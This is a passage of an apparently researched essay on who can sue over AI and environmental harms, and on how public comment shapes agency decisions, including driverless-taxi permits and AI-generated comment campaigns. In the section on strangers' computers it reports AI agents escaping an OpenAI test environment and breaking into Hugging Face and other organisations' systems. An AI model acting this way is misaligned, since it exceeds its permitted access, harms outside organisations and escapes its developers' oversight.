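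The families clearly suffered an injury, but it is less clear that OpenAI owed them a legal duty, since American courts don't usually expect people to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. California has made an exception since 1976 for therapists whose patients threaten somebody, and the families may need a court to accept something similar for a company that monitors its customers' conversations. Even a win would come too late for the victims, who couldn't protect themselves because they didn't have the warning that OpenAI had.

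### Strangers' computers

In the summer of 2026, AI developers harmed outsiders more directly. In July, hundreds of AI agents got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't find out until days later, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed in November. Anthropic then reviewed its past tests and found that its models had entered three companies' systems, as Mike Masnick recounts on the technology blog Techdirt. These companies hadn't agreed to be part of any test, and they learned of the intrusions only afterwards. The nonprofits list other targets, including an Australian government healthcare database and the Philadelphia police, who received a false report. If a healthcare database like that one holds patients'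 records, the patients depend on the developer and the agency to tell them about an intrusion.

Masnick thinks criminal charges are unlikely. The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at either company had decided to break in.

A few days after Anthropic's disclosure, the Ninth Circuit ruled on Amazon and Perplexity, treating the shopping assistant as a tool and the customer as the person who had accessed Amazon's site. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had applied the anti-hacking law to AI agents. But Perplexity was heavily involved in how the assistant used the site. In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the judges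 explain that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating Amazon's site.

*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, objects that a provider that does more than Perplexity did may become the legal actor, and that the judges did not define when this happens. It points to an earlier case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, whose software helped customers buy tickets in bulk. If the customer is always the actor, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued RMG's customers instead.

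The summer's tests had no customer, so the developer is the obvious person behind the tool. That doesn't make the developer guilty of hacking, because it didn't intend the break-in. Ana would be in a similar position if her agent got into an account she never told it to access.

The organisations can also sue for their losses, and their standing would be fairly clear. They would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer took less care than it should have. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would owe its victims nothing. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

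Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) collects news reports that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both companies in October and that the EU's AI Office requested information. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. These inquiries may change how developers run tests, but they do not by themselves compensate the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

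### Suing over a danger to everyone

In September 2026, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* addressed whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. Lawyers answered "Not So Fast", according to the headline.

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns for AI safety, sued in 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show that it had adopted comprehensive safety measures. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), for lack of standing. Hunt had written that AI "could" disrupt jobs, tourism and the Hawaiian language, and the judge held that these possibilities were too speculative to count as an injury. The judge also found that Hunt hadn't shown that these harms would affect him differently from other residents, and that his expertise didn't give him a personal stake.

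The judge said that banning OpenAI would provide little redress if rival companies with comparable systems could stay. Hunt replied that a partial remedy had been enough in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The judge distinguished that case because Congress had given people a right to challenge the agency, whereas no statute gave Hunt a comparable right. Hunt was free to revise his complaint. In October 2025, OpenAI again argued that future harms weren't an injury and that an injunction wouldn't cure them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025).

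The comparison with other residents is the weakest part of the ruling, because federal courts can recognise an injury that many people share. The objection that the harm is speculative is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on the risk being small. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Even if only a hundredth of that figure represented serious harm to an ordinary person, each person's risk would be over 300 times the highest skin cancer risk in the methyl bromide case, where the D.C. Circuit granted standing.

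But the judges in that case had expert estimates of how many cancers the pesticide would cause. Amodei's figure is a personal judgement, and a court can't check the steps that lead to it. Under *Clapper*, a judge would want to know which system will do the damage, how it will escape control or reach a criminal, why the safeguards will fail and how the harm will reach the plaintiff. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post by a non-lawyer, concludes that American law is better at stopping people from repeating roughly the same harm than at anticipating a new one. Hugging Face has already been injured, but the Supreme Court held in 1983 that a past injury isn't enough for an injunction unless the plaintiff will probably suffer it again.

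The nonprofits' suit partly addresses these problems. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business together on 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). An order against all of them would do much more than one against OpenAI alone, though developers abroad could continue their work. The complaint also mentions the summer's intrusions, so it doesn't rest entirely on predictions.

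The nonprofits avoided Article III by suing in a California court, under the state's unfair competition law. Since 2004, that law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property through the unfair practice. In 2023 the state's highest court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the spending isn't just preparation for a lawsuit. A year later the US Supreme Court refused to let the anti-abortion medical associations establish federal standing in much the same way.

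Even if the plaintiffs have standing, they would have to convince a judge that existing law forbids the practices they are challenging. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including AI systems' recursive self-improvement and the release of systems that can escape their developers' control. No court had ruled on the suit by mid-November.

Customers who want AI to advance faster may find it easier to sue than bystanders who fear it. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. The users may still lose, but collusion among competitors is a more familiar kind of claim than fear of a product.

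### Pushing back

Many people challenge AI systems without going to court. Pi and colleagues examined 43 disputes in which identifiable people made a specific demand of whoever built, used or governed a system. Affected individuals usually complained or sued after they had lost something. Public-interest groups took up harms spread over many people, while unions and employees often objected before any harm had happened. Regulators also appear among the challengers, because some of them lacked the power to make a company obey. The institutions responded in six ways:

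| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada told a customer that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions |
| Deny or play down the harm | Cruise, a driverless-car company, at first left key details out of its report to regulators about a car that had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restrict who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it because it is based in New York |
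| Defend the system | Arkansas officials called a formula that cut many people's home care "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Withhold information | Idaho called its Medicaid formula a trade secret |
| Concede slowly or partially | Amazon appealed against fines and continued the disputed practice in the meantime |

Many of these arguments eventually failed, but the people complaining had to spend time and money to defeat them. Winning didn't always lead to enforcement either. Several European regulators have fined Clearview, but it has largely avoided paying because it has no base in the EU.

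Four disputes ended within a year, including one in which British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades in 2020. The harm was obvious, the students knew whom to blame, and the government could use teachers' assessments instead. Campaigns against future harms did worse. Pi and colleagues cite opposition to facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, Google employees' protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In each case the demand also threatened something the institution badly wanted to keep, so it's hard to say how much it mattered that the harm hadn't happened yet. For such cases, Pi and colleagues suggest first gathering evidence, for instance through coordinated freedom of information requests, and securing procedural safeguards.

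The researchers chose well-documented cases, many of which they found by searching for words like "lawsuit" and "protest". Their sample can't show how often people succeed, and it leaves out people like Ben, who may never find out they have anything to contest.

### Who else could sue?

One proposal is to copy the citizen suits in American environmental law, which Percival defends. A citizen must warn the government before suing, and the government can stop the suit by adequately pursuing the case itself (Fortune 2026). Congress could, for example, require developers to report every intrusion to the organisation affected and let citizens enforce that duty. But under *Lujan*, each citizen would still have to show a concrete injury, so people who only face a risk would gain little. Companies and law firms also want courts to narrow citizen suits, and Fortune reports that their campaign won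 federal support in the summer of 2026.

Congress could instead give affected people a right to a procedure, such as an assessment and a hearing before an agency hands decisions to software. Like the neighbour of the proposed dam, they could enforce this right without proving that it would change the outcome. Hunt lacked this kind of right. It would suit benefits claimants, because the agency knows who they are and each has money at stake. The main objection is that winning may not change the decision. With a general-purpose model, it's also unclear who is affected directly enough to be in the neighbour's position. If everyone is, a federal court may still find that nobody has a concrete interest to protect.

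Some people at risk can't sue for themselves. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the law professor Christopher Stone proposed that courts appoint guardians to sue on behalf of rivers and forests, as they do for people who can't manage their own affairs. In *Existential Advocacy* (2024), Bliss asks how lawyers who speak for marginalised groups might also speak for future generations. A public advocate could represent everyone exposed to AI's risks, with a budget and expertise that few of them have.

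These people want different things. Some are patients hoping that AI will find a cure, and an advocate who sued for a pause would be acting against their wishes. In an American federal court, the advocate would presumably also have to show that somebody faced an imminent injury, as Hunt did. Governments can also weaken an advocate they find inconvenient. Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy in another office four years later.

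State attorneys general already have staff and legal powers, and they can often enforce consumer law in their own courts without showing a personal injury. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September asked the judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though the timing doesn't prove that the suit was the reason. Claims Journal reports that eight more states sued in October, partly to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

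But attorneys general choose their cases, and many are elected politicians who may prefer popular targets. The laws they rely on are also poorly suited to cases about bystanders. The Florida Attorney General's Office bases its complaint on a law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, so it blames mass shootings partly on what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT.

Another objection concerns what judges can sensibly order. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* discusses a couple's lawsuit that asked a court to make OpenAI require age verification, among other things. It praises the complaint but says that such an order would amount to public policy. An order to stop developing new models would be a much larger policy, and a single state judge could impose it on people across the country. Still, an attorney general who asks for such an order answers to voters or elected officials,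 unlike a private group.

Liability largely removes the need to decide in advance who may sue, because anyone who suffers a loss can claim for it. If the SAFE AI Act made developers strictly liable to third parties, meaning liable however careful they had been, it would meet Hawthorne's concern about negligence and give companies a financial reason to protect people they will never deal with. This seems a good remedy for a company like Hugging Face, which can identify the intruder and count its losses. It would do less for Ben, who is unlikely to hire a lawyer over one airline seat.

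Liability is least useful for the largest harms. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Once the damage exceeds what a developer and its insurers can pay, greater liability gives the developer no further reason to be careful. People exposed to such a risk need someone who can intervene before the harm happens.

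## Has public participation changed environmental decisions?

Under environmental law, ordinary people usually intervene by commenting on a proposal before any harm happens. Americans have done this for more than fifty years, so there is a record to check, but what counts as success depends on what people want from participation. It may lead to better decisions, for example if a villager points out that an incinerator's ash would wash into a well. It may make influence fairer by giving the villagers some of the attention that the developer already gets. It may also make people more willing to accept the result, even if they lose. One of these can happen without the others. If a rich suburb hires good lawyers and gets the incinerator moved to a poor one, participation has changed the decision, but the site may be no better and the influence was less fair.

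### What agencies change after hearing comments

Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, examined 108 American environmental impact statements from a 22-year period. They checked whether the agency had changed its alternatives, its preferred alternative or its plan for reducing harm, and whether it credited public comments for the change.

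| What the agency changed | Statements with this change | Statements where it credited comments |
|---|---|---|
| The alternatives | 78 of 108 | 69 |
| The plan for reducing harm | 45 of 108 | 45 |
| The preferred alternative | 21 of 104 | 21 |

By the study's count, comments led to a substantive change in 62% of cases. Some of the figures are inconsistent. Agencies credited comments for new or altered alternatives in 69 of 108 cases, or 64%, which is more than the 62% for all substantive changes. The abstract gives the share of cases that ended with a new preferred alternative as 11%, but 21 of 104 cases is 20%. On either figure, agencies often adjusted a plan after hearing from the public and much less often chose a different one.

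These numbers depend on agencies' own explanations of why they made changes. An agency that wants to look responsive may credit the public for a change it was going to make anyway. Companies and other government bodies also comment on these statements, so a change doesn't show that the neighbours got what they wanted. In an opinion article about the research, Stava, Emerson and colleagues write that government makes better decisions when the public speaks up. They may well be right, but a count of changes doesn't measure whether the decisions got better.

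For *Democracy in Practice* (2002), Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford scored 239 published case studies of public participation in American environmental decisions on whether each process had brought public values into the decision, improved its substance, resolved conflict, built trust and educated people. Most of the cases did reasonably well. How officials ran the process mattered more than how bitter the dispute had been beforehand, and intensive methods such as negotiation scored better than ordinary hearings. But negotiators sometimes reached agreement by leaving out awkward people or issues, which makes the outcome easier to accept but distributes influence less fairly. Researchers also tend to write up unusual cases, so the average hearing is probably worse than the average published case.

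In 2008 a panel of the US National Research Council reviewed the wider literature in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making*. It concluded that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions and leaves everyone better able to take part next time when it is done well, but can make matters worse when it is done badly. The panel's conditions for doing it well included starting early, paying for enough staff and having an agency that intends to use what it hears, a condition that many comment periods fail to meet.

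The evidence on acceptance comes mostly from surveys. In 2018 Jeremy Firestone and colleagues published a survey of 1,705 Americans who lived within five miles of a wind turbine. People who thought the planning process had been fair tended to like their local wind farm more, though some may have called the process fair because they liked the result. Ordinary comment periods seem to do little for acceptance. *Public Comment Periods and Federal Environmental Impact Statements* reports that citizens often feel disenfranchised throughout the process.

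### Who sues, and who wins

People who think an agency ignored them can sue under NEPA. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers 387 appeals decided between 2013 and 2022. It reports that campaign groups and other nonprofits brought 72% of the challenges, and that agencies won about 80%. On average, appeals ended 4.2 years after the agency published its review. The institute, a think tank that wants the United States to build energy projects faster, concludes that such lawsuits overwhelmingly serve to delay projects.

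The sample can't support such a broad conclusion. Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* points out that appeals are the second stage of a lawsuit, so the study missed every case that ended in a trial court. The 4.2-year figure also doesn't measure delay, because it includes the time before anybody sued, and developers can often keep building unless a judge orders them to stop.

The institute then extended its data to more than 1,400 cases in both kinds of court. In Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover*, the median project spent one year and seven months in legal proceedings, and 7% spent more than six years. Judges found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to redo some of its work in 26% of rulings. That rate is hard to reconcile with the claim that the suits are mostly baseless. It also doesn't account for agencies that wrote a better study because they expected a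 lawsuit. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) calls the new report more candid about its limits, but objects that its recommendations ignore them.

By contrast, *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) summarised 1,499 court opinions over thirteen years and found one lawsuit for every 450 NEPA decisions, the figure that Columbia Law School's commentary cited. It also found that the rate was falling. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, replied that nearly all of those NEPA decisions were categorical exclusions, for things like staff picnics that nobody would sue over.

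Both sides have a point, and their numbers can be combined. The Breakthrough Institute says that full impact statements make up about 1% of reviews but 37% of trial court rulings. If the same proportions held for Ruple and Race's decisions, the chance of a lawsuit over a full statement would be:

(0.37 ÷ 450) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 8%, or about one in twelve

This is rough, because the two studies cover different years and one case can produce several rulings. But it suggests that lawsuits are very rare for NEPA decisions overall and fairly common for the big projects people argue about.

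Since then the institute's position has shifted. The legal changes of 2025 and 2026 left agencies free to skip a draft statement, and the Interior Department approved one uranium mine after an 11-day review. Breakthrough Institute's *The NEPA Everyone Is Arguing About Doesn’t Exist Anymore* now proposes that Congress require draft statements for major projects and guarantee public comment on them. In return, only people who had commented on the draft could sue. The institute would drop a further condition in a bill called the SPEED Act, which required each plaintiff to have raised a point nobody else had made. Under that condition, if two neighbours had complained about the same noise, one of them might have lost the right to sue. The institute's version seems a reasonable trade for people who know about a project in time to comment, but anyone who first heard of it when construction began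 would be unable to sue.

### Consulting after the decision

A common complaint about public consultations is that officials have already decided. In 2003 the British government promised "the fullest public consultation" before any decision to build new nuclear power stations. It held a short consultation in 2006 and then backed new stations. Greenpeace sued, and in February 2007 the High Court ruled that the consultation had been seriously flawed, partly because the government had given people too little information about costs and waste. Tony Blair, the prime minister, said that the ruling "won't affect the policy at all". The government then held a longer consultation and backed nuclear power again in January 2008.

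The second consultation may have improved the government's reasons, but it probably couldn't have changed the decision. France has tried to avoid this problem by consulting earlier. Since the 1990s, a national commission has organised debates on very large projects while the developer can still drop them, and the developer must announce afterwards what it intends to do. People can argue about whether to build at all, not just about details such as where to plant trees, but the developer doesn't have to agree with them.

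### Time, money and a thousand pages

Commenting takes time, and companies can pay people to do it. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, examined 90 American standards for toxic air pollution. Industry submitted about 81% of the comments and public interest groups about 4%. Industry also had far more contact with officials before they published a proposal, when the text was easiest to change. Companies know their own plants, so their comments may have improved the standards, but the process did a poor job of sharing influence.

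Governments can help affected groups participate by paying their costs. In the 1970s Canada asked a judge, Thomas Berger, to examine a plan for a gas pipeline down the Mackenzie Valley in the far north. The inquiry funded Indigenous and environmental groups to prepare evidence, and Berger held hearings in 35 communities, often in the residents' own languages. In 1977 he recommended a ten-year delay so that the government could settle Indigenous land claims first. Nobody built the pipeline, though a rival route and changing gas prices also contributed to that outcome. Canada still funds participants in federal assessments. This funding costs little compared with a pipeline, but Berger's inquiry took three years, and few governments would now wait that long.

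Even people with time to spare may be unable to read the documents. Around 1990 a company wanted to build a toxic waste incinerator near Kettleman City, a small farming town in California where about 40% of the residents spoke only Spanish. Kings County produced an environmental report of roughly a thousand pages in English and refused to translate it. In 1991 a state judge held that this had effectively excluded the residents from the decision. The company dropped the incinerator plan in 1993.

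Translation helped the people of Kettleman City mainly by giving them a legal argument, because a thousand pages on combustion chemistry would have been hard to read in Spanish too. Lawsuits tend to make this problem worse by encouraging agencies to write longer studies, which may be safer in court but which fewer people will read. Judges defer to an agency on subjects it has studied and are much less patient about subjects it left out. A 2023 article by Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson, quoted on the forestry blog The Smokey Wire (2023), describes the resulting game of "cat and mouse", in which opponents look for something the agency missed and the agency studies everything to protect itself.

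### A reply is enough

American agencies must respond to the substance of public comments but needn't follow them. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* examined prominent federal regulations and found that requests to clarify the wording led to changes more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded much less often. Agencies answered legal objections in the most detail, presumably because a court might review the rule, but rarely changed the policy because of them. The legal scholar E. Donald Elliott described the comment process as "primarily a method for compiling a record for judicial review" (quoted in *COVID-19 pediatric vaccine authorization, FDA authority, and individual misperception of risk*).

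Shapiro's results look less encouraging than Stava's, but the two may be compatible. An agency can add a culvert to a road plan much more easily than it can abandon a policy that the White House wants.

Courts have sometimes required agencies to give adequate answers to public comments. The Dakota Access oil pipeline runs under a reservoir just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The Army Corps of Engineers approved the crossing after a short assessment, although the tribe's experts disputed its estimates of how quickly the operator would notice a leak and how much oil could escape. The Corps responded to the experts, but in 2020 a federal judge found that its answers left serious scientific disputes unresolved and ordered a full impact statement. An appeals court agreed the next year. The tribe's comments had exposed a weak study, but the oil kept flowing while the Corps wrote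 a new one. The judges also relied on a government-wide rule that treated scientific controversy as a sign of significant environmental effects, and that rule no longer exists.

### Suing for time

Some opponents mainly want delay, because a project delayed long enough may lose its funding. The Breakthrough Institute gives the example of the Smokey Project, a plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of California's Mendocino National Forest to reduce wildfire damage. Conservation Congress sued in 2013 to protect the northern spotted owl, and the case lasted until 2019. In August 2020, the largest fire in California's recorded history burned the whole site, including the owls' habitat.

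The details make this case weaker evidence for NEPA's critics than it first seems. In 2017 the trial judge found that the Forest Service had broken the law by failing to look hard enough at the owl or to consider reasonable alternatives. The judge lifted the order against the project in March 2018, more than two years before the fire. The institute concedes that nobody can tell how much difference 7,000 acres would have made to a fire of over a million. Still, if the plan was sound, the dispute over its environmental review left the forest unprotected for several years.

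Congress had already tried a remedy for this kind of project in a 2003 law on wildfire prevention. The law lets people object to the projects it covers only if they commented earlier, and it limits preliminary court orders against those projects to 60 days at a time, though a judge can renew them. Although not every forest project falls under the law, forest management still attracted more lawsuits than any other type of project in the institute's later data, which suggests that requiring opponents to comment first won't deter determined ones.

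### Twenty thousand emails

People still send comments in bulk. When the Trump administration reviewed national monuments in 2017, it received more than two million comments and said in its own summary that they overwhelmingly favoured keeping the monuments as they were. The president then cut one of them, Bears Ears in Utah, by about 85%. Federal law allows officials to discount the numbers. Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that agencies must consider what comments argue but need not consider how many they receive. Jeff Ruch of PEER, a group that supports public employees, says that one letter raising five issues needs five answers, while a hundred letters about the same issue need only one.

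Elected and appointed boards are more likely to consider how many comments they receive. In June 2025, the air quality board for the Los Angeles region considered rules that would have charged manufacturers fees on gas heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. The agency expected the cleaner air to save about 2,500 lives. The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while its agenda items usually attract fewer than ten. It rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

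Matt Klink, a consultant with ties to the gas industry, had hired CiviClick to produce the emails. One of them thanked the agency's director for opposing his agency's rule. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied. Two had sent their emails, and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be between about 15% and 95%.

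CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform, but its chief executive denies using AI in this campaign and says that it contacted over half a million people. So there is good evidence that the comments were suspect, but weaker evidence that AI wrote them. It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the vote, which had a margin of two, so one member switching sides would have produced a tie. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation, cites agency insiders who thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But it adds that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to Klink, and that a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

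A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area had less success. Green found in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (2026) that a software company using AI had sent at least 85 letters against a rule on gas water heaters. A business group, the Bay Area Council, paid for them. After the letters arrived, air district staff recommended delaying the rule by a year, but the board voted in November to go ahead, according to Sierra Club's *Bay Area Air District moves forward with nation’s strongest water heater standards* (2026). By then the source of the letters was public.

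If someone signs your name to a letter you never saw, they have taken your influence for their own use, whether or not the letter changes the decision. This also harms genuine commenters, because officials start to doubt everyone. Comment counts were unreliable even without AI. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a form on the federal comment website that let anyone claim to represent up to 999,999 people. Marcum and Haddad's test raised the count for one public lands proposal from 310 to over a million. The government removed the question from the form in September 2026.

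The Los Angeles agency has considered a secure portal that checks whether each sender is a real person. A California bill introduced in February 2026, SB 1159, would let public bodies ignore comments from AI systems. Its sponsor, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, said in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that the effort of commenting used to show officials how much people cared, and AI can eliminate that effort. An identity check would catch stolen names, but it wouldn't show how much people care, because a real person can also send a letter in two seconds. Stricter checks also put off people who worry about their privacy, and online comments had made it easier for carers, shift workers and disabled people to take part.

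### Help with the argument

AI might do more good by helping people read the documents. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that it could translate technical material into plain language, identify the assumptions a decision depends on and let the public ask questions about a huge file at little cost. Agencies could use it to sort comments. He mentions a recent change to the American limit on fine particles in the air, in which officials took three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number.

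Ruch's rule shows why this could matter. Suppose a villager asks an AI system to check the incinerator study, and it finds that the engineers assumed an average wind speed, although the air in the valley is still for half the winter. The villager knows the valley and can confirm this. The agency has to address that one comment, and a judge may later ask how it did so, whereas the agency could answer twenty thousand emails saying that people dislike smoke with a single paragraph.

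Caputo proposes this but reports no trial of it. The developer will have the same tools and better data, so the gap between developer and villager may not close. A system that misreads the study could also lead the villager to object to an error that isn't there, giving the agency one more comment to dismiss. And a tool that helps people find objections could easily be used to mass-produce them. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets a person register their opposition to housing once and then sends an objection to every project under review.

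## Has public participation changed decisions about AI?

Researchers could compare 108 environmental impact statements, but there are only a handful of well-documented cases of the public trying to influence a decision about AI or something close to it. Most of these cases are known because they caused controversy or because the organisers wrote them up, so they aren't a random sample and can't show how often participation works.

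### Six and a half hours in San Francisco

Two state agencies regulate driverless taxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in them. Cities make neither decision. In December 2022 Waymo, a sister company of Google, applied to the commission to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, also wanted to expand.

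Anyone could comment, and 38 organisations and politicians wrote in support of Waymo, including the American Council of the Blind and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). San Francisco's transport agencies and its Mayor's Office on Disability protested. They asked for conditions rather than a ban: gradual growth of the fleet, no driverless service downtown or at peak hours for the time being, and public data on how often the cars stopped unexpectedly in traffic.

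Commission staff ruled that this wasn't a proper protest. Under the commission's rules, a protest can't reopen an earlier order or rest purely on policy objections. A 2020 order had already settled what a company must show to get a permit, and it set no limit on fleet size and no minimum standard of past performance. The commission had therefore settled the question San Franciscans most wanted to discuss before they could point to cars blocking their streets.

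The city also struggled to prove its case. Mission Local (2023) reports that the city's fire department had logged 55 incidents in which driverless cars got in the way of crews or nearly hit them, and its transport agency had logged about 600 unexpected stops and other disruptions. The commission found the incidents concerning but called the city's reports "anecdotes", too weak to change its findings. The companies' own reports to the commission contained better data, but the public could see only redacted versions. The commission had the stronger argument about injury crashes. The city said Waymo's cars had been in at least four, but a safety driver was on board each time, and in three of the crashes a human driver had rear-ended Waymo's car.

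On 10 August 2023 the commissioners heard six and a half hours of public comment for and against the companies, then approved both applications by three votes to one. Every member of the city's Board of Supervisors opposed the expansion. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been Cruise's lawyer until 2021, but the law barred him from voting on such matters for only a year. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against, wanted to wait until 1 November so that the companies could explain how they would stay out of the way at emergencies. Critics were promised further discussion and reminded that cities could issue traffic tickets, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023).

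### What changed after the accident

Cruise lost its permission in less than three months. According to the California Globe, it halved its San Francisco fleet within weeks, after more accidents, and in late October the DMV ordered it to stop driverless operations in the state. By then one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had hit. The order came about a week before the date Shiroma had proposed, so if her colleagues had waited, they would have had no Cruise application to approve. Waiting might not have prevented the accident, though, because Cruise already ran a limited service.

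Waymo kept its permit. San Francisco asked the commission to reconsider, warning of the continuing threat to emergency crews, but the approval survived the legal challenge. Much of what local officials had wanted arrived later, mostly in rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 and describes in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026):

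| What local officials wanted | The commission's answer in 2023 | The position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on fleet size, hours and places | No limits | The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area and speed when public safety requires it |
| Data on cars that stop in traffic | A promise to work on data rules | Companies must report immobilised vehicles |
| Protection for emergency crews | Waymo should be "proactive" with them | Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, and clear an emergency zone within two minutes of an order |
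| Local control over where the cars operate | Refused | Still refused, except in emergency zones |

Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The commission's remark about tickets leaves out this process, which matters because a ticket for a moving violation normally goes to a driver.

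San Francisco's complaints probably helped, because they documented the blocked fire engines. But the Cruise accident, a 2024 state law and three more years of experience also came in between, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

Local objections have not stopped later expansions either. In March 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission (2024) approved Waymo's move into Los Angeles and further down the San Francisco Peninsula over five protests, four of them from local governments or transport agencies. The commission's staff approved another expansion, which San Diego's transit agency had opposed, in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The agency feared that stalled cars would block its trolleys, and cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Staff ruled the objection out of scope, though they had separately asked Waymo how it protects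 riders during such disruptions.

They told the agency to take its wider complaints to the commission's rulemaking, where it makes new policy, though that forum suits organisations with lawyers. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, summarises filings from companies, airports, unions and city agencies, but only three comments from the general public, all asking for transparency. Ride-hail drivers and local officials have also asked the commission to let local leaders regulate the cars, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

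Airports are different because a company needs the airport's permission to carry passengers there. San Francisco owns its airport, and in September 2025 the airport agreed to let Waymo in by stages, first with a specialist behind the wheel, then with employees as passengers, and finally with the paying public. The city had asked for a similar gradual start on its streets in 2023, but at the airport it could require one without proving that the cars were dangerous.

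A slower start also has disadvantages. Waymo's later safety studies found that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and many of the blind and disabled people who wrote to the commission wanted the service soon. The city's success at the airport doesn't show that it was right about the streets.

### Oakland's council can say no

Oakland gives its elected council a similar power over surveillance technology. In 2013 and 2014, residents learned that a security project for the port was growing into a surveillance centre for the whole city. They packed council meetings until the council limited the project to the port. The city then set up a Privacy Advisory Commission of volunteers, and in 2018 it passed a law requiring police and other departments to get the council's approval before they buy or use surveillance technology.

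A department that wants such technology must publish a report on its effects and a policy for its use. The privacy commission discusses both in public and makes a recommendation. The council then decides whether the benefits outweigh the costs and any harm to civil liberties. Residents can sue if the city breaks the law.

The council banned the city's use of face recognition in 2019 and of predictive policing about a year and a half later. But it has approved most of what the police have asked for, including gunshot detectors, licence plate readers and drones. In December 2025 it voted seven to one to approve a $2.25 million contract for cameras from Flock, a company that makes plate readers, although the privacy commission had declined to support the deal and many residents spoke against it. The council attached conditions on who could see the data.

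Counting refusals probably understates the law's effect, because a department may rewrite or drop a proposal it expects to be refused. The privacy commission seems to influence how the police use a technology much more than whether they get it. The law covers only surveillance, so software that calculates somebody's benefits without monitoring anyone could fall outside it.

### New York's missing list

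In 2017 James Vacca, a member of New York's city council, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of the software they used to make decisions about people. The council instead passed a weaker law that created a task force of officials, academics and advocates. The task force was supposed to recommend how people could get an explanation of an automated decision and what the city should do for anyone a system had harmed.

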